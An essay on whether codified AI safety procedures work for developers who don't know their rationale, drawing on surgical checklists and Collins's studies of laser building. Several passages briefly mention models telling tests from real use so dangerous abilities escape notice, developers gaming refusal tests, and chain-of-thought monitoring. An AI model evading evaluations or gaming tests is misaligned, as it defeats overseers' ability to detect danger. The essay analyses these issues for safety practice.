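# Whether AI safety procedures work for developers who do not understand them

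## What it means to write safety down for someone else

AI safety procedures are written instructions for finding and reducing the dangers of artificial intelligence systems. Developers use them to test a model before release, to decide what to do if a test finds a danger, and to show regulators and customers that they have done so. Many of these procedures began as the working habits of a few specialists. Companies without such specialists now get them through published guides and templates and, in the European Union and California, through law. People disagree about whether the procedures still make systems safer when those following them do not know the reasons behind them. Safety researchers in aviation and other industries have argued over the same question since at least the 1980s.

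Suppose two teams are about to release the same model, and both have a checklist with the line "run this test before release". The test is a set of tasks that someone trying to make biological weapons might want help with. The first team runs each task once, sees the model fail nearly all of them, and ticks the line. The second team also knows that the test should catch any help a determined user could get out of the model, and that such a user would try more than once. If the model has a one-in-five chance of solving a given task on each independent attempt, a single run misses the ability four times out of five, whereas ten runs reveal it at least once about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). So the second team runs every task ten times and gives the model the tools such a user would have. Both teams tick the same line, so their checklists don't show that they tested the model differently.

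Codifying a practice means writing it down as steps, rules or software checks that others can follow. The line on the checklist, for example, codifies the habit of testing before release. The rationale of a step is the hazard it addresses and how it reduces that hazard. Here the hazard is what a determined user could do with the model, and the test reduces it by exposing a dangerous ability while the company can still hold the model back.

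AI developers codify several safety practices. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of hacking exercises with an automatic score. Elicitation means getting the model to show its full ability in a test, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or extra training; running each task ten times is a simple form of it. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses before others do, as when a bank's staff spend a week trying to talk its chatbot into revealing account details. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company might argue that a coding assistant can do no serious damage because it works on an isolated computer, and attach the results of attempts to get past the isolation.

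### Four demands on a follower

Someone who works from another person's procedure may have to carry out a step, carry it out well, adapt it when conditions change, or devise a new step for a new hazard. A single document can require all four. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in-the-blank policy from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A small developer that adopts it fills in a score limit for each of several benchmarks (standard public tests) and runs them on its model. If the scores stay under the limits and the model has had no special training on chemical or biological data, the developer treats the model as posing no catastrophic risk. Almost anyone who can run the software can follow these steps.

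Doing it well is harder. For tests of agents, meaning models that act over many steps with software tools, METR wants the developer to try several tool set-ups and read the transcripts for simple failures, which helps only if the reader can recognise one. The developer may also have to adapt the procedure, for example when it connects its model to a web browser and must judge whether last month's scores are still valid. Eventually, it may meet a hazard that its list doesn't cover. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can escape notice until after release. Changing the limit on a benchmark score does not solve that problem.

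A team's good record at carrying out safety steps is weak evidence that it could devise one. A person can follow a step from the text alone, but devising one requires understanding how harm comes about, which procedures usually don't explain. The record also covers only hazards that somebody had already foreseen. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 leading AI companies against 65 criteria, and most of the companies came out near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

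Adapting a procedure can also be dangerous. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes a double bind in which people can stick to a rule that no longer fits, or depart from it and get the departure wrong. In the 1949 Mann Gulch fire in the United States, the firefighters who died were the ones who obeyed the standing order to carry their tools everywhere. When smoke filled the cockpit of an airliner near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, the co-pilot wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists. The aircraft crashed, killing all 229 people aboard. The crew could not tell how bad the fire was or whether a quicker landing would succeed, so Dekker does not conclude that the captain should have just dropped the checklists. Dekker proposes training people in when and how to adapt.

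In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that a person who understands a safety argument can reason through it, explain it, predict how it would fare if something changed, challenge it, and revise it. People need to predict and revise to adapt a step, and they find hazards missing from the list by challenging the argument. This breakdown is still a proposal, because Barrett and colleagues have devised tests for the five abilities but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

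### Who may lack the rationale

A downstream developer builds a product on a model that someone else made, or trains that model further. An example is a start-up that turns a free model into a homework tutor. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 such developers and surveyed 86. Half of the interviewees relied on the companies that supplied their models, data or services to have followed good safety practice. In the survey, 86% agreed that gaps in technical knowledge make it hard to prevent failures, though only three interviewees had brought up the problem themselves.

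Companies new to the most advanced AI work make their own models, but they can borrow their safety rules from a leading developer. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The earliest example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 of these policies. All 12 cover safeguards on release and some form of accountability. Only seven cover full elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything a model can do, so that a test doesn't miss dangerous capabilities. The other five companies may do this without writing it down, but a newcomer that copies one of their policies won't learn about it there.

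METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is free for any company to copy and use as its own. METR warns in square brackets that the safeguards it lists "may not actually be sufficient" for the risks they are matched with, and its web page *Published company policies*, which links to both templates, describes them as illustrations, not recommendations. A company that turns the draft into a finished policy will naturally delete the bracketed notes, including this warning.

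Engineers inside the leading laboratories can also work under rules without knowing the reasons for them. The same METR draft tells developers not to directly train a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer or action, to look well-behaved. An engineer who finds rude or alarming passages in that text might reasonably want to train them away, unless somebody has explained that colleagues read it to catch misbehaviour. There is little published evidence on how often engineers are in this position.

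### What a written rule leaves out

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Tacit knowledge is know-how that practitioners use but have not put, or cannot put, into words. Most cyclists, for example, could not explain how they keep their balance. A tester relies on similar knowledge when they sense from a glance at a failed run that the model gave up because a tool was broken, not because the task was too hard. With effort, writers can put some of this knowledge into a text, as METR did in its advice about reading transcripts. But experts often do not notice what they are leaving out, and then the reader gets a procedure that looks complete but lacks the part that made it work.

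Written rules also tend to need something countable, which brings a second difficulty. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials rely on it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, as the rule that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. The cause is gaming, which means satisfying the wording or the measure of a requirement without serving its purpose. A developer games a safety test if it trains its model to refuse the 200 dangerous requests in the test but leaves the model as willing as before to answer other dangerous requests.

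People can game a measure in this sense while acting in good faith. Accounting researchers use the term "surrogation" for managers gradually coming to treat a measure as the thing it measures, such as believing that the customer survey score is customer satisfaction. A team that knows the target score but not the reason for it can only aim at the score. METR's template for smaller developers does state that simple benchmarks are only an approximate proxy for dangerous abilities, but this caveat is useful only to readers who know what the benchmarks are a proxy for.

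### Two answers

Hale and Borys, in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research on workplace safety rules from 1986 onwards and found two competing views of rules. In one, managers set fixed limits and suppress violations, while in the other, workers are experts who keep making and revising the rules to fit the situation. The dispute over AI procedures is much the same.

Those who trust procedures hold that good ones exist so that not everyone has to be an expert. Experts are scarce, and written rules let their knowledge protect people they will never meet. Experts also forget things, which is one reason surgical teams use checklists. Commercial aviation is the standard example of how uniform procedures can improve safety. The developers in Gao and colleagues' study complained of having too few staff and no AI safety specialist to ask, and the paper recommends that researchers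 and policymakers write them a checklist and keep it up to date. Companies could also copy one another. Stelling and colleagues estimate that a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median of 18%, though the scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. Barrett and colleagues also allow for "warranted deference", where a decision-maker cannot reconstruct part of an argument but knows what role it plays and has good grounds to trust the people who produced it.

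Their opponents argue that procedures followed without understanding either fail, because no text can specify every circumstance in which it applies, or turn into paperwork. Dekker points out that engineers could automate the checklist pilots run before landing, yet no airliner has a fully automatic one, because landings differ in timing, workload and priorities. Workers in a labour dispute can halt a business by following every rule. Some computer-security specialists go further and argue that safe design depends on a habit of looking for ways things could go wrong, which no list can supply. On paperwork, *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines 12 tools that help companies work out their duties under the European Union's AI law, and concludes that a poor one may give developers "a false sense of confidence". Barrett and colleagues have a similar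 worry about safety cases. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but under time pressure, and with AI drafting the text, a company can now produce a coherent document that nobody involved understands.

Much of the disagreement is about what the job demands. People can safely follow a step without knowing the reason for it if the hazard doesn't change and the text can spell the step out fully. AI development fits that description badly, since the models change every few months and the hazards change with them. Still, it may be enough for a few people to understand the procedures, provided they notice when one no longer fits and have the authority to change it.

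### Execution failure and design failure

When a procedure fails to prevent harm, the cause is either an execution failure or a design failure. In an execution failure, someone skips a written step or does not do it as written. In a design failure, people do the step as written, but it does not provide the intended safety.

Suppose a chatbot company has a rule that before each release, it must send the model a list of 200 dangerous requests, and must not release the model if it complies with more than 10. An engineer runs the test, and the model complies with 4. A colleague then retrains the model, and the company releases the new version without testing it again. The new version would have complied with 30. This is an execution failure, because following the rule would have stopped the release.

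Now suppose the engineer tests Friday's version with all 200 requests, it complies with 4, and the company releases it. All the requests on the list are in English and fit in a single message. Users soon find that the model will help with the same things if they ask in another language or spread the request over five messages. The failure lies in the rule's design, since everyone followed it.

The remedies differ in how much understanding they require. An engineer who knew why the test exists would probably have rerun it on Friday, but a software lock that blocks any untested version would have worked as well without anyone understanding the test. A lock would not fix the narrow list, because someone has to recognize that its 200 English sentences are standing in for every dangerous request a user might make.

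The common definition of medical error offers a close parallel. *What do family physicians consider an error?* traces it to the US Institute of Medicine, which drew on the work of the psychologist James Reason. The definition covers errors of execution, where an action does not go as planned, and errors of planning, where the plan itself is wrong. Reason used the word "mistake" only for errors of planning, and *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* adds, following him, that people naturally reach for a ready-made answer to a problem. With a codified procedure, one person usually writes the plan and another carries it out, often in a different organisation, so the person present when the plan fails may be the least able to recognise the failure.

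Design failures can go unnoticed for years while the safety record looks clean. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger's *A shrinking path to safety*, from the Edinburgh Futures Institute, gives the example of carmakers who tested with crash-test dummies modelled on the average man and produced cars that protected women less well. Pulse oximeters, the clips that read blood oxygen through the skin, were less accurate on darker skin, and during the COVID pandemic they routinely missed dangerously low levels. The engineers in both cases were technical experts, but their expertise in the device did not guarantee that they understood the hazard.

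Some failures are hard to classify. METR's template for smaller developers allows them to use, "where appropriate", techniques that improve a model's score, such as letting it reason at length or taking the most common of many answers. A novice who uses none of them has still followed the step as written, though an expert would call the test botched. Under the definitions above, this is a design failure, because the step relied on judgement the novice did not have.

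### What kind of evidence there is

No controlled trial seems to have compared AI teams that understand their procedures with teams that do not. Such a trial would give similar teams the same instructions, explain the rationale to a random half, plant hazards that the instructions do not cover, and count how many each half caught. Comparing existing companies is a poor substitute. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on safety pledges they made to the US government. The six that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, all score at least 66%, while the other ten average 40.7%, and companies that signed later tend to score lower. Better understanding might explain the gap, but so might larger staffs or the technical guides that the association publishes partly to help companies keep such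 pledges. The scores also measure how well companies kept their pledges rather than how much harm they avoided. The usable evidence therefore comes from cases where people followed procedures that others had written, in operating theatres, physics laboratories and software firms as well as AI companies.

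## The surgical safety checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) issued the Surgical Safety Checklist, a list of 19 checks for operating teams worldwide. A team goes through it aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Some checks confirm facts, such as the patient's identity or whether the patient received an antibiotic within the past hour. Others prompt the team to share information, as when everyone gives their name and role, or the surgeon says how much blood the patient might lose. Few of the people who now use the checklist helped write it, and researchers have measured its effects on hundreds of thousands of patients. That makes it the best-measured test of whether a written procedure can improve safety when people other than its designers use it. However, the users are trained surgeons, anaesthetists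 and nurses, who understand surgery even though they may not know why the list exists.

### Why experts might need a list

Atul Gawande, the American surgeon who led the WHO project, argues for checklists in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009). He attributes much of the harm in modern medicine to doctors failing to apply what they already know, rather than to ignorance. Every surgeon knows that the antibiotic should go in before the incision, but may still forget it because the case is urgent or because the anaesthetist usually sees to it. A checklist catches the omission in a few seconds, and works equally well when the surgeon is tired.

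Gawande's main medical example was the work of Peter Pronovost, an intensive care doctor at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. In 2001 Pronovost wrote down five steps for putting in a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein near the heart and can carry bacteria into the blood. Doctors learn these steps in training, such as washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with antiseptic. Pronovost had nurses watch for a month, and they saw doctors skip at least one step with more than a third of patients. The hospital then gave nurses the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step. Over the next year, the share of patients with a line infection after ten days fell from 11% to zero.

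On this argument, a doctor does not need to think about the reason for a step while doing it, because the thinking went into the list beforehand. This is why the checklist's promoters wanted lists to be "short, extremely simple, and carefully tested in the real world", in the words of Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*. Gawande thought forgetting was only part of the problem. In Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009), he also blamed gaps in teamwork, in rich countries as well as poor ones.

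### Eight hospitals, before and after

The project's own team ran the first large test. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, before the checklist was introduced and another 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Complications fell at every site, but the drop was statistically significant at only three of the eight.

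Why patients did better after hospitals adopted the list is less clear. The researchers tracked six basic measures, including a check of the airway, a timely antibiotic and a count of the sponges at the end. Staff carried out all six for 34.2% of patients before the list and 56.7% after. At one hospital in a rich country, the figure rose only from 94.1% to 94.2%, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better memory for the six steps cannot explain that drop. The introductions and briefings might, but the researchers could not measure how often teams did them. Some of the improvement may also have had nothing to do with the list.

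This last possibility arises in any study that compares the same place before and after a change. Suppose a hospital's infections are already falling by a tenth each year because it has bought better dressings. If it adopts a checklist in January and compares that year with the previous one, the list will seem to have prevented a tenth of the infections even if nobody reads it. A hospital that adopts a list after an unusually bad year will probably improve anyway, since the next year is likely to be closer to average. Staff may also take more care simply because they know someone is counting infections.

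Haynes and colleagues knew about these problems. They kept the study under a year so that a general trend would have little time to affect the results, and they found that having an observer in the room made no difference. They could not randomly assign the checklist to only some operating rooms, because staff in the others would soon have picked up the same habits.

### Ontario and Norway

Results were less encouraging in Ontario, where the government told hospitals to publish their rates of checklist use from 2010 and nearly all of them adopted a list. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 operations. Deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Chance could account for both differences.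 The result for deaths is compatible with anything from a cut of about a fifth to a very slight rise, so a modest benefit remains possible, but not a halving like the one in the eight hospitals. This was also a before-and-after study, so any general improvement in care over the period would have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

A stepped-wedge trial lets researchers separate a procedure's effect from the background trend. Every department eventually gets the new procedure, but the researchers draw lots for the order, so during the rollout some departments are using it while others wait. If outcomes are improving everywhere, they improve in the waiting departments too, and the researchers can subtract that improvement. Arvid Haugen and colleagues ran such a trial of the checklist at two Norwegian hospitals, one with 1,100 beds and one with 300, and published it in 2015.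 Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%, and patients went home 0.8 days sooner on average. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance.

This is the strongest single piece of evidence that the checklist can work, although two hospitals cannot represent all hospitals. In *Causal analysis of World Health Organizationʼs surgical safety checklist implementation quality*, Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) later examined whether high-quality use of the checklist improved care, such as the timing of antibiotics, and in turn reduced complications. They found the benefit where teams had used all three parts. This fits the idea that the checklist's effect depends on how people use it, but teams that complete it may also be more careful in other ways.

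Other studies have had mixed results. The review *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* covers 25 of them, including one of 45,591 patients in 28 European countries that found no clear relationship between patterns of checklist use and death rates in individual countries. But *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, reports that deaths after surgery in Scotland fell by 36.6% in relative terms after hospitals introduced the checklist. Patients who did not have surgery saw no such improvement, so better hospital care in general does not explain the fall. The checklist was part of a national safety programme, however, and other parts of the programme may have contributed.

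### Michigan and the English copy

Pronovost took the five steps for central lines from one hospital to 103 intensive care units, most of them in Michigan. In 2006 Pronovost and colleagues reported that the average infection rate had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months. (A catheter-day is one patient with a line in place for one day.) The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The study had no control group, and the hospitals reported their own infection rates, although the organisers asked for infection-control staff from outside the units to do the reporting.

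*Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) recounts later research suggesting that the effect was real. In-hospital deaths fell in 95 of the Michigan hospitals relative to 364 others in the surrounding region, though deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. In a randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals that used the programme cut infections faster than the general trend.

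From 2009 to 2011, England tried to repeat Michigan's success in more than 200 intensive care units, in a programme called Matching Michigan. Infections in adult units fell by 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days. The units joined in four groups, one after another, and infections fell just as fast in those still waiting to join. Researchers doing a simple before-and-after study would have missed this and credited the programme with the whole drop. Each new group started at about the rate the previous group had already reached. Infections that patients had caught before they arrived in intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell along with the rest. Units that sent staff to both training days reported their data more reliably than others but had no fewer infections.

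The five steps may still be useful. England's health department had made nearly the same steps official policy in 2007, and the waiting units could read about the programme online. The infection counts are also open to doubt, because a unit that takes fewer blood samples will find fewer infections. Among 17 units that the organisers checked, the number of blood cultures ranged from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient-days.

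### What happened behind the ticks

Most of these studies compare periods when hospitals had the checklist with periods when they did not. They provide much less evidence about whether surgical teams carried out the checks on it. Hospitals usually judge that from their own records, in which a nurse ticks off each item on a screen.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared checklist records with video of 45 gynaecological operations in an operating room in Copenhagen. The records showed 89% of the items as done, but the video showed 47%. In the video, no team completed more than 72% of the items. The gap was widest at the pause before the first cut, where nurses had ticked 95% of the items but the teams had covered 47%. Half of those pauses lasted about 40 seconds or less. At the last pause, before the patient left the room, the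 records showed the check in 93% of operations, but the video showed it in 80%.

The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse silently reading the patient's wristband did not count. Staff therefore probably made more than 47% of the checks. But silent checks miss part of the list's purpose, which is for everyone in the room to hear the answers. The staff had also agreed to be filmed, so they may have been more careful than usual.

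An earlier American study found the same thing. For *Implementing a surgical checklist: More than checking a box* (2012), Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed that teams had always completed the checks before the first cut. They saw no operation in which the team did every item. *What Good Are Surgical Safety Checklists?*, from the American association of operating-room nurses (AORN), tells hospitals not to trust audits of the paperwork and suggests sending in "secret shoppers" to watch.

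A nurse may tick an item that nobody mentioned without being dishonest. The patient's allergies may already be on the chart, and the software may require every box to be ticked before the operation can go ahead in the records. But if a hospital or ministry then judges safety by the ticks, Goodhart's law applies, because staff can tick boxes more easily than they can have the conversation the checklist is meant to prompt.

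Getting teams to use the list properly is still a problem. Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues (2025), in *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use*, studied attempts to raise compliance at a large public hospital in Croatia. *Implementation of Surgical Safety Checklists in Orthopaedic Surgery*, a review from December 2025, is largely about compliance and the obstacles to it. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, a review from July 2026, still links the list with fewer complications and deaths across many kinds of surgery. Both reviews describe existing studies and do not add a trial that would settle the disagreement between the Ontario and Norwegian findings.

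### Two readings of Ontario

In an editorial published with the Ontario study, Harvard patient safety researcher Lucian Leape said the most likely explanation was that the teams had not really used the list, even though hospitals reported using it in about 98% of operations. This would be an execution failure in the previous section's terms. The films from Copenhagen make his explanation easy to believe, because the records there also looked excellent. The government's order gave hospitals a reason to report high figures, and three months is a short time to change how a surgical team talks.

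The other possible explanation for Ontario's result is that teams did use the checklist, but there were few errors left for it to prevent. If a hospital already gives antibiotics on time to nearly every patient, a reminder to do so will save few lives. Ontario's death rate was already 0.71%, about half the starting rate in the eight-hospital study. In that study, the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at hospitals in poorer countries. At hospitals in richer countries it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

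Norway counts against this second reading, because it is a rich country with good hospitals and complications there still fell by about two-fifths. Complications also fell at the rich-country hospital in the first study where adherence to the six basic measures was near 94% throughout. The comparison with Ontario is imperfect, because the Norwegian researchers counted many more kinds of complications. They found them in a fifth of operations before the checklist, against fewer than one in 25 in Ontario. The first reading seems better supported, but nobody filmed Ontario's operating rooms, so it remains an inference from other places.

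Staff who believe their care is already good have little reason to take a new checklist seriously, so they may rush it. Researchers saw roughly this in England, where staff in many intensive care units thought the Matching Michigan programme was addressing a problem they had already solved. In one unit, somebody crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

### Whether explaining the reasons helped

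The most direct evidence on explanation comes from five hospitals in Washington State, where Conley, Singer and colleagues (2011) interviewed surgeons and the people in charge of introducing the checklist for *Effective surgical safety checklist implementation*. Success depended on whether those leaders could explain persuasively why staff should use the checklist and show them how, adapting it as they went. Staff used it thoroughly where leaders did both. If leaders did neither, staff became frustrated, lost interest and eventually stopped using it, even when the hospital had ordered everyone to use it.

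The study covered only five hospitals and relied on interviews instead of counting complications. A leader who explains things well is probably good at other parts of the job too. *4 Keys for Implementing Patient Safety Checklists at Your Hospital* (2015), a guide from the patient-safety group PPAHS, quotes Sara Singer, one of the researchers, as saying that "explaining why" might have included "pulling on somebody's heart strings", going through the evidence, or giving an important example. Some of this teaches people how a step prevents harm, but some only convinces them that the step matters. Being convinced may be enough to make them do the step, but it would not help them adapt it.

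In Michigan, explanation was combined with a good deal of pressure. *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) calls it a myth that a "simple checklist" brought the infections down. Pronovost, the list's best-known champion, co-wrote the paper. Many intensive care staff had regarded line infections as a normal part of the work. At workshops they heard about Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection, and saw figures showing that infection rates varied widely between units. Each unit then wrote its own version of the checklist around the five steps.

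A nurse watched every insertion and could stop the doctor, or telephone the programme's leaders if the doctor refused. No nurse ever made that call, but some got doctors to stop by threatening to. Every month each unit saw its infection rate beside those of the whole group, and if a unit didn't send its data, the leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive. The paper warns that a hospital that copies only the checklist is like the islanders in the physicist Richard Feynman's story, who built imitation runways and waited for aircraft to land.

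This account is plausible, but it is a theory that the programme's leaders and three social scientists developed afterwards, and nobody had observed the wards while the programme ran. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues did observe the English version, spending about 910 hours in 19 intensive care units, 17 of which were taking part. One of the 17 changed radically, five improved on what they were already doing, and 11 changed little. Staff in only eight units understood that they were meant to use the checklist while putting the line in, rather than fill it out afterwards. Staff in only two used it that way consistently.

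Yet hygiene was mostly very good in all 19 units, including the two outside the programme. Staff had learned the steps from earlier campaigns, and many followed them reliably without the checklist or much interest in the programme. So a team can misunderstand what a checklist is for and still follow its steps if it has learned them some other way.

The English wards also show that knowing the reasons is not always enough. A junior doctor told the researchers about putting in central lines wearing only a pair of gloves, because the senior doctor did it that way and would make the rest of the day miserable for anyone who objected. The junior already understood the risk of infection. In the unit that changed most, a senior doctor asked nurses to watch senior staff insert lines and to interrupt if they saw a mistake, so that juniors could see that the rules applied to everyone. That unit had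 also just discovered that its infection rate was high.

People who ask for the reasons behind a procedure sometimes decide that the reasons are poor. Matching Michigan recommended wearing a hat and mask to insert a line, and some senior doctors refused because they thought the evidence was weak. A doctor who followed the list without thinking would have worn the hat, though it may not have protected the patient. A hospital that wants its staff to understand a procedure has to be ready for them to disagree with it.

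Overall, this evidence supports explaining the reasons for the checklist, mainly because staff who see no point in a list tend to stop using it properly. But it is of little use for judging how much of the benefit comes from understanding, because none of these studies compared teams given the list and its reasons with teams given only the list, while keeping the training, the nurses' authority and the feedback the same.

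### Why surgery suits a checklist

Surgery is unusually well suited to checklists. Its main hazards are well known and change slowly. Bacteria, for example, have long entered wounds by the same routes. Checklist designers could name in advance most of the omissions they wanted to catch, and a trained nurse or surgeon can usually tell when a check does not apply.

Teams also get a lot of practice. When the WHO list came out, surgeons were performing about 234 million operations a year, and eight hospitals could gather enough patients in under a year to detect a one-fifth fall in complications. Most of the harm appears within 30 days. In Michigan, staff put up posters showing the number of weeks since the last infection, so they could see whether their effort was working. English hospitals had no national count of line infections before Matching Michigan. Doctors and other specialists set up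 a lasting programme in 2011 to build one, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a paper from January 2025.

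## Building a laser from published instructions

Surgical teams already knew how to do almost everything on their checklist. Written instructions are less likely to work when readers have never done the job and must learn it from the text. The sociologist Harry Collins found such a case in the early 1970s, among physicists who were trying to build a new kind of laser. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and then at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Several teams had tried to build one from written sources alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded that way.

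### What the readers had to go on

A TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser makes a powerful infrared beam from carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. At that pressure, electricity tends to jump through a gas in a single spark, but the laser needs it to spread evenly. The inventors, at a Canadian defence laboratory, solved this by sending the current across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for a spark to form. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler model could build another in a few days.

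The Canadians had a working laser in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. They published a journal article that June, and papers citing it soon appeared at a rate of about 13 a quarter. Few of these were much use as instructions. Some scientists thought the early articles would have misled a builder more than they helped. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

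Later papers gave more detail, and one included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American team set out to build a laser from it, but first telephoned its authors to check the measurements, and after the call decided to make the electrodes (the metal parts that the current passes between) from a different material. The Commoncog blog post *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge* quotes Collins's later verdict that even papers this detailed were not enough. Only scientists who had spent time with people who had built a working laser could build their own.

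Collins traced 12 transfers of know-how between laboratories. In four of them, somebody worked at another laboratory for a while. The rest relied on visits and telephone calls. After a visit, scientists often went home, built a laser that failed, and got back in touch with more questions. A government defence laboratory that Collins calls "Grimbledon" taught most of the British teams, while a Scottish university learned from Americans its staff already knew. Every laboratory that taught another had built a working laser itself. Twice, scientists tried to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed.

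Collins found the laboratories by asking each one to name others, which could have missed a team working alone from journal articles. He therefore also searched citations and grant applications and sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, but found no such team. The study is small and covers only one device, and Collins does not claim that building the laser from text was impossible.

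The study may also make written instructions look worse than they are, because the laboratories were rivals and many of the papers were meant to claim credit. Scientists would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing, or, as one put it, tell "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". An organisation that publishes a safety guide for others to use presumably wants it to work.

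### A short wire and a banister rail

Secrecy explains only some of what the papers left out. The wire leading to the top of the laser had to be short because a longer wire has more inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, and the laser needs its current very suddenly. In the early days scientists did not necessarily know this, and those who copied a working laser copied its short wire "without knowing why", as Collins put it (quoted in Thornton 2013, *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*). A scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised that another team's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, a part that everyone then thought unimportant, and said that only past experience had made this visible. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but they gave up when it did not work and they could not tell why.

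Instructions could also include unnecessary requirements. For one model, the original laboratory gave other teams equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to cut the metal very precisely. One team found this impossible. Meanwhile, another British laboratory filed the shape roughly by hand, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimates that sharing this information could have saved about six months and £2,000.

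Many of the teams that built a working laser did not understand it, so a lack of understanding alone does not explain why other teams failed. People who copied the short wire without knowing the reason for it still got a working laser. Even the experts were unsure how the later model worked, and one told Collins of having four contradictory theories. Visitors mostly took home a method that already worked. Understanding became useful when something went wrong, as when the Canadian scientist spotted the importance of the transformer. It could also have saved the team with the electrodes a lot of trouble, since anyone who knew what the shape was for could have judged how roughly it could be made.

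Thornton objects that if no one knew the wire's length mattered, it is odd to call this tacit knowledge. Builders had just copied the short wire along with the rest of the laser. The objection seems right, and it makes the problem worse for anyone who wants to codify a practice. Patient interviews can draw out what experts know but haven't said, but they would not have revealed that the wire's length mattered.

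### Twenty years of ringing sapphire

Collins found a similar problem among physicists planning detectors for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space from events such as colliding stars. The detectors needed mirrors made of a material that keeps ringing for a long time when struck. Physicists measure this with the quality factor, or Q, which is higher when the ringing dies away more slowly. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had been reporting Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire. Nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

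To measure a crystal's Q, the experimenter hangs it in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating, and times how fast the vibration fades. But if energy leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, the measured Q will be too low. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins describes how a group at Glasgow University learned to prevent this. In 1998 the group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls "Checkhov" then spent a week in Glasgow. Afterwards the group tried 20 ways of hanging a crystal he had left behind, but never measured a Q above about 20 million. Checkhov then checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned with another in the summer of 1999, and after a further week of working together they measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group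 later repeated the result in California with no Russian present.

Some of what Checkhov showed them was already in print. The Russian group had mentioned in a book that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. But the right amount was hard to put into words, and the Glasgow group learned to judge it by eye. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow scientists found that some of them had better skin for this than others. The book also had a drawing of a crystal hanging from a very short thread. The short thread helped, but a reader could easily have taken the drawing for a rough sketch.

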